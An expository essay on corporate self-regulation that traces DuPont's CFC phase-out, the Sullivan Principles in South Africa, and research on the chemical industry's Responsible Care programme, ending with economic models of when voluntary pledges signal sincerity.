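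In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the atmospheric models with this growth included and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

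Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, set out the new policy in a DuPont statement of September 1986. He still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels. But scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth and might not be able to for decades, so he concluded that it would be prudent to limit emissions worldwide through a United Nations agreement. For the previous twelve years, DuPont had treated this uncertainty as a reason to wait. Glas also wrote that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives to bring substitutes into production.

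Even a freeze would have changed the market. A carmaker planning ten years of air conditioners could not rely on a refrigerant whose total supply could never grow, so it would look for a replacement. European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted to exploit it.

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels and cut it by 20 percent by mid-1994 and a further 30 percent by mid-1999. DuPont supported the treaty, partly to avoid American rules that might have come faster and applied to it alone. The company wanted assurances that European producers would not gain an advantage, and it told the US Senate that no imminent crisis called for unilateral regulation.

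### Three weeks in March 1988

Research aircraft then flew into the ozone hole and found high levels of chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above). By November 1987 scientists had confirmed that chlorine was the main cause of the hole. In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*.

Heckert refused on March 4. He wrote that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He added that there was no available measure of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, reprints this part of the letter. Heckert judged that the 1975 test had not been met, nearly four months after scientists had tied the Antarctic losses to chlorine.

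On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Earlier models had predicted such losses only in the distant future. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont reduce production, and senior management agreed. On March 24, twenty days after Heckert's letter, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

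This announcement was also conditional. A DuPont spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (*Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*) that the company expected to be out of most CFCs by the end of the century if it could develop nontoxic substitutes and a way to make them commercially. Safety tests had recently shown that one of DuPont's promising cleaning solvents was highly toxic to laboratory animals. Its main hope for refrigeration, a chlorine-free compound called 134a, needed at least five more years of testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

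Even so, DuPont had gone well beyond the treaty, which required only a 50 percent cut. It was also ahead of the US government, as the EPA's head first called for going beyond the Protocol in September 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. Two of the other four American producers, Pennwalt and Allied-Signal, said that summer that they would leave the business but gave no date. An official of the air-conditioning industry, which feared for its supplies, suspected that some company would still be willing to make CFCs to replace the lost supply.

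### Profit or science

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported regulation because of its economic interests, along with the politics of the ozone hole and the threat of American rules. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned thin margins since the late 1970s, and large customers demanded discounts. DuPont's managers expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. Making them required difficult chemistry and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large companies could compete.

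A smaller market can be worth more to a producer. Suppose a company sells 100 tonnes of CFCs a year at $1,000 a tonne and earns a 5 percent profit, or $5,000. If its customers later buy only 40 tonnes of a substitute a year, but at $7,000 a tonne and a 10 percent margin, it earns $28,000, from which it has to recover the cost of the new plant.

Customers could afford the higher price. If a $600 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price adds $18, or 3 percent. But no refrigerator maker would pay the extra $18 while its competitors could still buy the old gas for $2. DuPont could not persuade customers to switch, and if it had stopped selling CFCs voluntarily, they would have bought them from other producers. It needed a rule that bound everyone, and a global rule would also raise rivals' costs, since smaller producers could not easily switch to making the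 new chemicals.

The transition also offered profits, because prices rise when a law caps supply and demand holds up. The EPA projected that the Protocol would bring the five US producers about $7 billion in profits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. An analyst told the paper that DuPont's profits from CFCs were 50 percent higher in 1987 than in 1986. DuPont said it would put most of those profits into research on alternatives, and Falkner reports that it committed over $30 million to this in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

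DuPont's managers gave a different account. Glas wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's position had evolved with the best available science. Heckert recalled that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act". Another official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody discussed the decision's financial effect during the week it was made. That may well be true, but it proves little if management had already settled the commercial question in 1986.

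The timing supports the managers to some extent. DuPont moved nine days after the panel's report, and no obvious commercial event in those weeks explains why it reversed the position in Heckert's letter. But ICI, Atochem and the companies that used CFCs could read the same report, and none moved as fast. Falkner points out that the panel had not proved the case conclusively and that its findings did not require any particular policy. DuPont could have kept defending the Protocol as a reasonable compromise, as most CFC users did. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's vice-president for external affairs wanted to announce first, before a rival could take the credit.

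DuPont's claim to have followed the science is hardest to reconcile with what its next chief executive, Edgar Woolard, said in 1990. In an interview quoted by Doyle, he said that in his opinion "it has not been proven that CFCs are harmful to the ozone". He thought there was a fairly good probability that they were, and that the company had to deal with that. This is a sensible attitude to risk, and close to Sam Johnson's in 1975. But it means that DuPont was abandoning CFCs while its chief executive considered the harm unproven, so the company cannot really have been waiting for proof.

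The profit account also has a difficulty, because DuPont already had thin margins and a list of substitutes in 1980, when it fought the EPA's proposal for wider limits. It probably did so because the limits would have applied only in the United States. DuPont had already lost business to European producers under one such rule, and a second would have given it a market for substitutes at home while ICI sold cheap CFCs everywhere else. Falkner adds that the treaty was a second-best outcome for the producers, who had resisted it for more than ten years.

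The two accounts can be reconciled, since the science explains when DuPont moved and the prospect of a regulated market for substitutes explains why it could afford to. CFCs brought in only 2 percent of its revenue in 1987, so even a complete failure would not have threatened the company. Nothing in the record shows DuPont accepting a large loss to protect the ozone layer. The stronger moral complaint is that from 1981 to 1985 it kept its pledge on paper but stopped the work that would have let it carry the pledge out. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school case, still asks students why the company did not act in the early 1970s.

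### From London to the end of production

In June 1990 governments met in London and amended the Protocol to end production of the main CFCs by 2000. The European Community had wanted 1997, but the United States and Japan held out for 2000, and DuPont doubted that 1997 was feasible. Rich countries also agreed to pay into a fund to help poorer ones make the change. The restraint that DuPont had announced alone in 1988 was now required of its competitors too, so it counts as overtaken by the treaty, and DuPont never had to stop production while its rivals were free to continue.

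DuPont now fought over how quickly to phase out CFCs. In January 1990 it testified that ending them by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. In 1991 it blocked a shareholder resolution calling for an end by 1995. That October, after new findings that ozone was thinning faster than expected, it moved its own deadline forward to 1996, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported. The new deadline was close to the one it had warned against less than two years earlier.

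DuPont resisted limits more strongly on HCFCs, the hydrogen-containing substitutes. These do much less damage than CFCs but still carry chlorine to the ozone layer, and DuPont planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with them. Its representatives argued that even the possibility of limits would discourage investment and keep customers on CFCs for longer. They were partly right, since a refrigerator maker would hesitate to redesign its products around a gas that might soon be illegal. Congress nevertheless limited HCFCs in 1990 and scheduled an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used. When governments set an international end date for HCFCs in Copenhagen in 1992, the American delegation won an exception until 2030 for air conditioners in large buildings.

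Congress also taxed CFCs, which took back part of the windfall that producers earned from scarcity. DuPont also lost some of the market it had hoped to convert to substitutes. Electronics companies bought the most profitable of its remaining CFCs to clean circuit boards. Rather than wait for a substitute, they switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of that CFC fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The managers who expected in 1986 to profit from regulation were right that they would, but they overestimated how much they would sell.

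In 1994, ahead of its own 1995 deadline, the German company Hoechst became the first chemical company to stop making CFCs. DuPont had planned to stop that year as well. But 140 million American cars had air conditioners that needed CFCs for servicing, and carmakers complained that supplies were running out. The US government, fearing a backlash from drivers, asked DuPont to keep making them for another year.

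The Copenhagen agreement required rich countries to end most CFC production by 1996 but let developing countries keep using the gases until 2010. In a full-page advertisement in April 1992, DuPont had promised to stop selling CFCs as soon as possible, but only in the "US and other developed countries".

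## The Sullivan Principles in South Africa, 1977 to 1994

American companies in South Africa agreed to the Sullivan Principles, a code that an outsider had written, and a consulting firm graded them on it every year. DuPont, by contrast, had written the condition in its own pledge and judged for itself whether the evidence met it.

Apartheid law barred Black workers from registered unions and from striking, reserved some skilled jobs for white workers, and segregated factory facilities. The pass laws restricted where Black people could live, and therefore where they could work.

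According to Webb's *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (2023), foreign companies often discriminated by choice, not because the law required it. In a survey of 50,000 employees, unskilled Black workers earned 25 percent as much as unskilled white workers. A company that promised to close such gaps was giving up savings it could legally have kept.

### The six principles

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors (GM) in 1971 and pressed GM and other companies to leave South Africa. By 1975 he had persuaded none of them, according to The Harvard Crimson, so he tried to change how they behaved there instead. On March 1, 1977, he announced six principles that GM and eleven other companies had signed.

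The signatories promised to desegregate their eating, washing and work areas, employ people of all races on fair terms, and give equal pay for equal or comparable work. They also promised to train non-white workers for skilled and supervisory jobs, promote more of them into management, and improve employees' housing, schooling and health care.

Many executives thought this went too far. Mobil's president warned Sullivan that interfering in another country's affairs would invite "government-to-government confrontation". The first version did not mention Black unions, partly because businesspeople objected. Sullivan added them in 1979, the year a South African government commission recommended that Black workers be free to join registered unions.

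The cigarette makers' code had covered all the main competitors in one market. Sullivan's signatories came from many industries, and in South Africa they competed mostly with local, European and Japanese companies that had not signed. Any signatory that raised wages therefore had higher costs than its rivals.

### Grading by questionnaire

Sullivan hired Arthur D. Little, a Boston consulting firm, to assess the companies, starting in 1978. The North Carolina Legislative Research Commission's *State Investments with South African Investors* (1986) reprints the firm's ninth report, from October 1985, which explains how it assessed them.

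Each company filled in a questionnaire. It first had to meet nine basic requirements, including desegregated facilities, equal benefits, and a lowest wage at least 30 percent above a local subsistence budget for a family of five or six. It could then earn up to 60 points for education, training and promotion, and community development. Arthur D. Little sorted the results into two passing grades, "Making Good Progress" and "Making Progress", and a failing grade, "Needs to Become More Active".

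The companies' own accountants had to verify four figures: total payroll, number of employees, how far the lowest wage exceeded the subsistence budget, and spending on education and community projects. They were not expected to judge whether facilities were actually desegregated or benefits equal. On those points Arthur D. Little relied on what the companies wrote. All but one of the 146 reporting units (some companies reported on several subsidiaries) wrote that their facilities were open to every race. The firm's staff visited South Africa every year, but the report mentions these visits only as a source of ideas for the next questionnaire.

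Arthur D. Little graded the companies against each other. If most of them raised their donations as a share of payroll, a company that gave the same as the year before would earn fewer points. This pushed standards up every year, but a good grade showed only that a company was doing well compared with other signatories. In 1985, 124 of the 146 units passed, with scores on the full questionnaire ranging from 1 to 53 out of 60. The firm did not publish individual scores.

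Self-reported grades could still embarrass a company. In 1980, the car-parts maker BorgWarner won a progressive reputation by negotiating with a union that represented Black workers. The union went on to more than double the monthly minimum wage there. BorgWarner received a failing grade that same year. Webb concludes that the reports were far from objective but did carry some information.

### How many workers the code reached

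The number of American signatories grew from 12 in 1977 to 128 in October 1984 and 178 a year later. The units that reported in 1985 employed 62,656 people. About 40 percent were white and 13 percent belonged to the group South Africa classed as Coloured (mixed race), so at most 47 percent, or about 29,000, were Black Africans. South Africa had some 22 million Black inhabitants. Even if only a quarter of them worked, the code would have covered about half of one percent of Black workers.

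In that reporting year the companies spent about 14 million rand on education and 25.6 million on housing, health, welfare and other community projects, roughly $20 million in total at the report's exchange rate. That was about 630 rand per employee, somewhat more than the average monthly subsistence budget for a family. Signatories had given $200 million to community projects since 1977, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups*.

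The code covered so few workers that it could do much for Black South Africans only if other employers copied it or the government changed the law. There are some signs that other employers did copy it. Arthur D. Little reported that they complained about signatories' higher wages and said some of their best people were leaving to work for signatories. But the firm helped to run the programme it was assessing, which the signatories' fees supported.

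### The extension of 1984

In November 1984 Sullivan expanded the code beyond the workplace to call for changes in South African law. The text that Sullivan (1985) later sent to Congress asked signatories to support Black businesses' right to open in cities and Black workers' freedom to seek jobs anywhere, to influence other employers, and to "support the ending of all apartheid laws". The signatories had now agreed to lobby the South African government, although companies would normally have avoided a foreign country's politics.

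They agreed unanimously that December. An advisory group of companies had helped draft the new language, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* (1985). Elizabeth Clark, an executive at the drug company Upjohn who worked on the draft, said the political atmosphere had probably made it easier to accept. American campaigners were then pressing pension funds and universities to sell their shares in companies operating in South Africa.

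The lobbying was optional in the first year and earned a company extra credit. It produced some results. One signatory wanted its Black, Coloured and Asian employees to attend a whites-only technical college near its plant. The company threatened to withdraw its white students, and a government minister agreed to open the college to all.

### Whether the code justified staying

Defenders of the code could point first to pay. In 1985 the lowest-paid employees outside rural areas earned on average 56 percent more than the subsistence budget, and one new signatory had to raise its lowest wages by 25 percent to meet the minimum. But that budget was very low, allowing a person two pairs of underwear and three pairs of socks a year.

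Progress on promotion was weaker. According to the 1985 report, Black workers filled 18 percent of supervisor vacancies, down from 26 percent a year earlier. Arthur D. Little called the decline in non-white hiring and promotion its major disappointment and thought the recession might partly explain it. Webb writes that managers at GM upgraded white hourly workers when they promoted Black ones, which preserved the gap between them.

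Black workers and union leaders disagreed about the code. One worker called it "a ray of sunshine" in a letter to Sullivan. Emma Mashinini, who led a union of shop and catering workers, called it "just good cosmetics for the outside world". Nelson Mthombeni, president of a textile workers' union, said some American companies cited their integrated canteens as a reason workers did not need a union. But other organisers targeted multinational companies because they could ask unions abroad to pressure head office, and a company that had publicly promised fair treatment was easier to embarrass.

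The more serious charge was that the code gave companies an excuse to stay in South Africa. Most of the large companies that Multinational Monitor surveyed in 1985 were quick to mention that they had signed the code and received high ratings. Investors used the code in the same way. In February 1985 the endowment board of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill resolved to hold shares in companies operating in South Africa only if they had signed the code. The board stated that it preferred this to selling its shares in all companies operating there.

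But the threat of divestment also gave the code much of its force. In 1982, Connecticut passed a law requiring the state to sell its shares in companies operating in South Africa unless the companies had one of the two passing grades and met some other conditions. Other states followed. A company with a failing grade could now lose shareholders. Early in 1985, 10 of the 61 companies with South African business in North Carolina's state portfolio had not signed the code. By the end of the year, only one of the 47 such companies in the state's main stock fund had not signed, partly because holdings had changed and partly because more companies had signed.

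The sociologist Gay Seidman studied the code as a test of voluntary monitoring in *Monitoring Multinationals* (2003). She argued that companies took part because the anti-apartheid movement kept up the pressure on them, and that the monitoring relied heavily on what managers chose to report. The timing of the signatures fits her argument about pressure. The principles had been available since 1977, but 50 more American companies signed in 1985, when shareholders and state legislatures were pressing hardest. The code was therefore partly an attempt by companies to pre-empt tougher laws, although Sullivan himself wanted such laws.

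Conservatives had the opposite complaint. In *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, Huber (1984) wrote that the voluntary code had become a "bureaucratic quagmire".

### The deadline and the 1986 Act

In 1985 Sullivan said that if South Africa had not ended apartheid by May 1987, he would call for every American company to leave and for a total trade embargo. He told Christianity Today that he would do so even though it would mean losing jobs and American influence. Unlike DuPont's pledge, the ultimatum had a fixed date, and anyone could see whether apartheid laws were still in force. But the companies that would have to carry out the threat had not agreed to do so.

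In April 1985 Sullivan urged Congress to make the principles compulsory for all American companies in South Africa, with penalties that included the loss of government contracts. He also wanted foreign companies that did business in both the United States and South Africa to follow them, which would have reduced the signatories' disadvantage against European and Japanese rivals.

In October 1986 the U.S. Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The Act banned new investment in South Africa and required any American employer with more than 25 workers there to follow a code of conduct very close to Sullivan's. The code added a seventh point, the right to join a union. The Act recommended but did not require the lobbying that Sullivan had added to his principles in 1984.

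The Act's new code was compulsory but weak. A company that ignored it lost the US government's help in marketing its exports abroad. The North Carolina Legislative Research Commission found no enforceable penalty and called the code "essentially unenforceable". The Act overtook the voluntary code only in a limited sense. It put signatories and other American employers under the same duty, but most of their competitors in South Africa were not American and so were not bound by it.

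The deadline passed on May 31, 1987, with apartheid still in place. Three days later Sullivan called on the nearly 200 American companies still in South Africa to leave within nine months, the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa* reported. He credited many companies with great strides towards equal opportunity, but Black South Africans still could not vote. According to *Disinvestment*, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, the chief minister of the KwaZulu homeland, said he deeply regretted the call.

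A council of 104 chief executives of signatory companies rejected a general withdrawal and promised to keep following the principles as long as their companies stayed. Its co-chairman Allan Murray, the head of Mobil, said they would "have to carry out the Sullivan Principles without Sullivan". The Reagan administration also wanted the companies to stay. Sullivan could write the rules and publish the grades but could not make a company leave.

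### Departures and buyers

More than 100 companies had already sold their South African subsidiaries in the 18 months before Sullivan's call. Their stated reasons included poor profits, political violence, the slow pace of reform and the new American laws. GM, which announced its departure in October 1986, had not made a profit in South Africa since 1982, so the profit it gave up by leaving may well have been zero or less.

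In December 1987 Congress made it more expensive for companies to stay in South Africa by ending the credit they could claim against their US tax for tax paid there. If a subsidiary earned $100 and paid $50 of it in South African tax, a company facing a 34 percent US rate would owe nothing more with the credit, because the $50 exceeded its $34 US tax bill. Without the credit, it could only deduct the $50 as a cost, so it would owe 34 percent of the remaining $50, or $17. Its profit after tax would fall by a third, from $50 to $33.

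Operations often changed little after an American company left. GM and IBM sold theirs very cheaply to local businessmen and continued to make their goods and technology available in South Africa. The buyers were usually white South Africans, though Coca-Cola and a few others tried to sell to Black-owned businesses. As with the polluting plants that American manufacturers sold under environmental pressure, the business continued under an owner who faced less scrutiny. A South African buyer had no American shareholders asking about its grade and was not bound by the 1986 Act's code, so a sale that ended an American company's connection with apartheid could also end its workers' protection. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Black anti-apartheid groups that had depended on the companies' donations faced a financial crisis as the companies left.

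GAO's *South Africa*, a report by Congress's audit agency, found that more than half of the American companies in the country withdrew after 1984, but direct US investment rose by 4 percent because companies reinvested about $199 million of their earnings there.

Investors seem to have thought that little was at stake for the parent companies. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) examined share prices around announcements of divestment pressure and corporate withdrawals. It found little discernible effect on companies with South African operations or on South Africa's own financial markets, and attributed this to the companies' small involvement there. Such a study cannot rule out a modest sacrifice. If a company worth $20 billion gave up a subsidiary worth $40 million, its shares should fall by 0.2 percent, which would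 be hard to detect among ordinary daily price changes. But the result is evidence against the idea that either staying under the code or leaving cost these companies much.

In November 1993, after Nelson Mandela and other South African leaders called for an end to economic sanctions, Congress repealed most of the 1986 Act along with the tax penalty. The U.S. Code's *Anti-Apartheid Program* (2020) records that the code of conduct stayed in force until June 8, 1994, when the president certified that a freely elected, non-racial government had taken office.

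## How researchers learned to tell costly restraint from cheap pledges

The effect of the Sullivan Principles is hard to measure because only signatories filled in Arthur D. Little's questionnaires. Researchers had a better chance to measure a code's effect in the US chemical industry. Responsible Care, the industry's post-Bhopal programme, covered every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, but more than a thousand other chemical companies were not members. From 1987 the EPA required both groups to report how much of each listed toxic chemical their plants released, so researchers could compare companies that had promised to do better with those that had not.

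### What the members promised

Members ratified Responsible Care in October 1989. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered when a careless one had an accident. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that a failure to self-regulate often hurts the industry as a whole rather than the company at fault. The companies therefore had a reason to set up a joint programme, though each also had a reason to leave the work to the others.

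The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no results for companies to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was partly responsible, since it limits how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

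### Whether members polluted less

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used the EPA reports to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then worked out how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that figure.

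Large companies, well-known companies and companies that made little besides chemicals were more likely to be members. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to be members. This would make sense if some of them joined for protection, since a company with a bad record has more to gain from looking like everyone else.

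After 1990, members improved their scores by 0.045 points a year less than comparable non-members, a gap of about a ninth of the typical spread in companies' yearly changes. King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. When the researchers counted by plant instead of by company, members' improvement sped up noticeably, but still by less than non-members'.

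These figures do not prove that membership made companies worse. When King and Lenox compared each company's scores only with its own at other times, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly, or the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to companies outside it. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not made members improve faster than other companies.

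The harder problem is that companies chose whether to join. If the companies that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to cut, they would have lagged behind with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for what economists call instrumental variables, which here were reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, if local politics force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, meeting the programme's standards then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member's plant for reasons unconnected with Louisiana. If such plants pollute more or less than similar plants outside the programme, membership is a more likely cause.

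An early draft found no reduction in pollution per employee on average, and several versions of the analysis showed toxicity-weighted air pollution increasing by 7 to 9 percent. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants of 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so joining offset three to four years of that decline.

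The method assumes that what happens in New Jersey does not affect pollution in Louisiana. The estimate would make the programme look better than it was if Dow learned something in New Jersey that helped it clean up in Louisiana, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana. The estimated size of the effect also changed a good deal between the draft and the final version. It seems safe to conclude that the early programme did not cut its members' pollution, but the size of the increase is less certain.

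### Accidents and outside certification

The results for accidents were different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used much the same approach on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a slide presentation of this research, describes reportable accidents as ones that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital.

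The 69 percent may be much too high. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found only 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate implies about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, so 0.66 fewer would be a fall of about 15 percent. Even so, they put the savings at $180 million a year.

The same programme could plausibly have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its own workers and makes the news, so a company that receives good safety advice has selfish reasons to follow it. Steady releases of a toxic chemical mostly harm other people, and few of them notice. A code without penalties may therefore be quite a good way to share useful knowledge but a bad way to make companies do things they would rather not do.

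In 2002 the industry answered Lenox's criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, saying it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed outside certification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* quotes King as saying that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

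If the trouble was that nobody checked, third-party certification should have helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after certification began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

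Serious accidents are rare, so Li and colleagues could have missed a modest improvement, and members may already have made the easy safety gains before 2005. Emissions are easier to measure, which makes the result of Vidovic and colleagues more damaging. One possible explanation is that the certifiers were checking the wrong thing. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste, but if the procedure does not say how much to cut, the company can pass the audit and pollute as much as before.

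The programme still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo third-party audits, and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. That cut is evidence for the programme only if non-members reduced theirs by less. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry, including non-members, fell by nearly half in the decade that King and Lenox studied.

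### Which companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to follow through.

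Short and Toffel argue that surveillance helped while threats did not because some kinds of enforcement strengthen a company's sense that it ought to comply and others undermine it. A simpler explanation is that if a regulator threatens to punish companies that do not sign, nearly all of them will sign, including those that have no intention of changing. Without a threat, the companies that sign are more likely to intend to change.

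The finding about poor records casts doubt on programmes like Responsible Care, which attracted a disproportionate number of heavy polluters. These companies had the most to gain from joining, and their promises were probably less reliable than other members'.

### When a pledge carries information

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered employers who cannot tell which applicants are able. A degree can help them identify able applicants even if it taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find studying so much harder that they decide it is not worth the effort. The same reasoning applies to companies that want the public to believe they are responsible.

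Let *G* be what a company gains if people believe it is sincere, for example through loyal customers, better recruits or fewer inspections. Making a pledge costs a sincere company *C*ₛ and an insincere one *C*ᵢ. A sincere company will make the pledge if *G* is more than *C*ₛ. An insincere one will stay silent if *G* is less than *C*ᵢ. The pledge therefore separates the two if

*C*ₛ < *G* < *C*ᵢ

Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to either kind of company, and that the pledge costs a sincere company 6 and an insincere one 15. The sincere company gains 4 by making the pledge, while the insincere one would lose 5 and so does not make it. Anyone who sees the pledge can therefore correctly conclude that the company is sincere. An act that is worthwhile only for the sincere is called a *costly signal*.

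The same pledge can leave the two companies with different net losses, even though both might give up 15 in profit. The sincere company cares about the harm its product does, and if it values preventing that harm at 9, its net loss is only 6. The difference between the companies' net losses matters here, not the amount. If both had a net loss of 6, both would make the pledge, and if both had a net loss of 15, neither would.

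When a promise is free, both companies make it, because each would gain 10 from being believed. If three in ten companies are sincere, then three in ten of those making the promise are sincere, so the public learns nothing from it. A sensible public will then stop rewarding the promise, and the gain of 10 will disappear.

The condition can also fail when a good reputation becomes more valuable. If a large customer decides to buy only from companies that have made the pledge, *G* might rise from 10 to 20. Copying the pledge still costs the insincere company 15, but it now makes a net gain of 5, so the pledge no longer separates sincere companies from insincere ones. A pledge may therefore stop working as a signal as more people come to care about responsible conduct.

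Conditional pledges are poor signals of sincerity. Say a company promises to stop selling a product if someone proves it harmful, stopping would cost 24, and the chance of such proof is one in four. A company that intends to keep its word expects the promise to cost it 6. A company that intends to break its word, and thinks nobody will punish it, expects the promise to cost it nothing. The pledge is therefore cheaper for the insincere company, whereas a signal of sincerity needs to be cheaper for the sincere one. Some companies that make such pledges may be sincere, but the public cannot tell which from the pledge alone.

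Membership of Responsible Care had a similar defect, because a company could adopt the codes on paper at little cost whether or not it meant to clean up. King and Lenox compare the result to a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike, and say it works only while outsiders find it hard to judge individual members' behavior.

### Restraint that costs money and still serves the company

In Spence's model, an expensive act can reveal what kind of company took it. But a company can have at least two other reasons to do more than the law requires, neither of which involves caring about the harm.

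Maxwell and colleagues explained in a 2000 paper how companies can pre-empt stricter laws. Consumers who want a stricter law have to organise and lobby for it, which is expensive. If companies clean up somewhat on their own, consumers have less to gain from a campaign and may decide not to start one.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 50 to campaigners and getting it passed would cost them 30. They would gain 20, so they campaign. If the companies voluntarily make a cut in pollution worth 21, the law would add only another 29. That is less than the campaign would cost, so the campaigners don't campaign, and the companies have avoided a cut worth 50 by making one worth 21. If the cost of a campaign fell to 10, the companies would have to make a cut worth more than 40 to prevent it.

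The campaigners are no worse off in this example, since they get 21 without spending anything, whereas a fight would have left them with 20. The losers are people who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign. The companies' restraint is real and costs them money, but its size depends on how easily their opponents can organise, not on how much harm the companies do.

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, considers a company that wants the government to require a clean technology. Two companies make the same product with a cheap, dirty technology. The government does not know whether the clean technology is affordable, and will not require it unless it has reason to think so. One company can use the clean technology more cheaply than its rival, so a law requiring it would raise both companies' costs, but the rival's by more.

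To convince the government that the clean technology is cheap, the better-placed company can adopt it before anyone requires it. The government has no reason to trust the company's word alone, because the company would profit from the law even if the technology were expensive, and so would say the same thing in either case.

Suppose the company earns 10 a year while both companies use the dirty technology. Under a law, it would earn 15 a year if the clean technology is cheap to run and 13 if it is expensive. If it switches alone, a year before the law, it earns 7 that year if the technology is cheap and 4 if it is expensive. With the cheap technology, it gives up 3 in the first year and gains 5 in the next, so it switches, but with the expensive one it would give up 6 to gain 3, so it doesn't. When the government sees the company switch, it can infer that the technology is affordable and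 passes the law.

This costly signal meets Spence's condition, but it shows that the clean technology is cheap, not that the company is virtuous. Denicolò shows that the company may switch even when the stricter law would do more harm than good. The idea helps explain some conduct that pre-emption does not, such as going beyond the law and then asking for a stricter one. Denicolò gives DuPont as an example, and the company's 1988 decision to give up CFCs before the treaty required it fits the model reasonably well.

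Another common explanation is that customers pay more for products from responsible companies. Denicolò finds this unconvincing where customers cannot see the difference, as with a cleaner process for making a chemical that another factory uses up. The explanation was more plausible for Johnson Wax, which printed its claim on the can.

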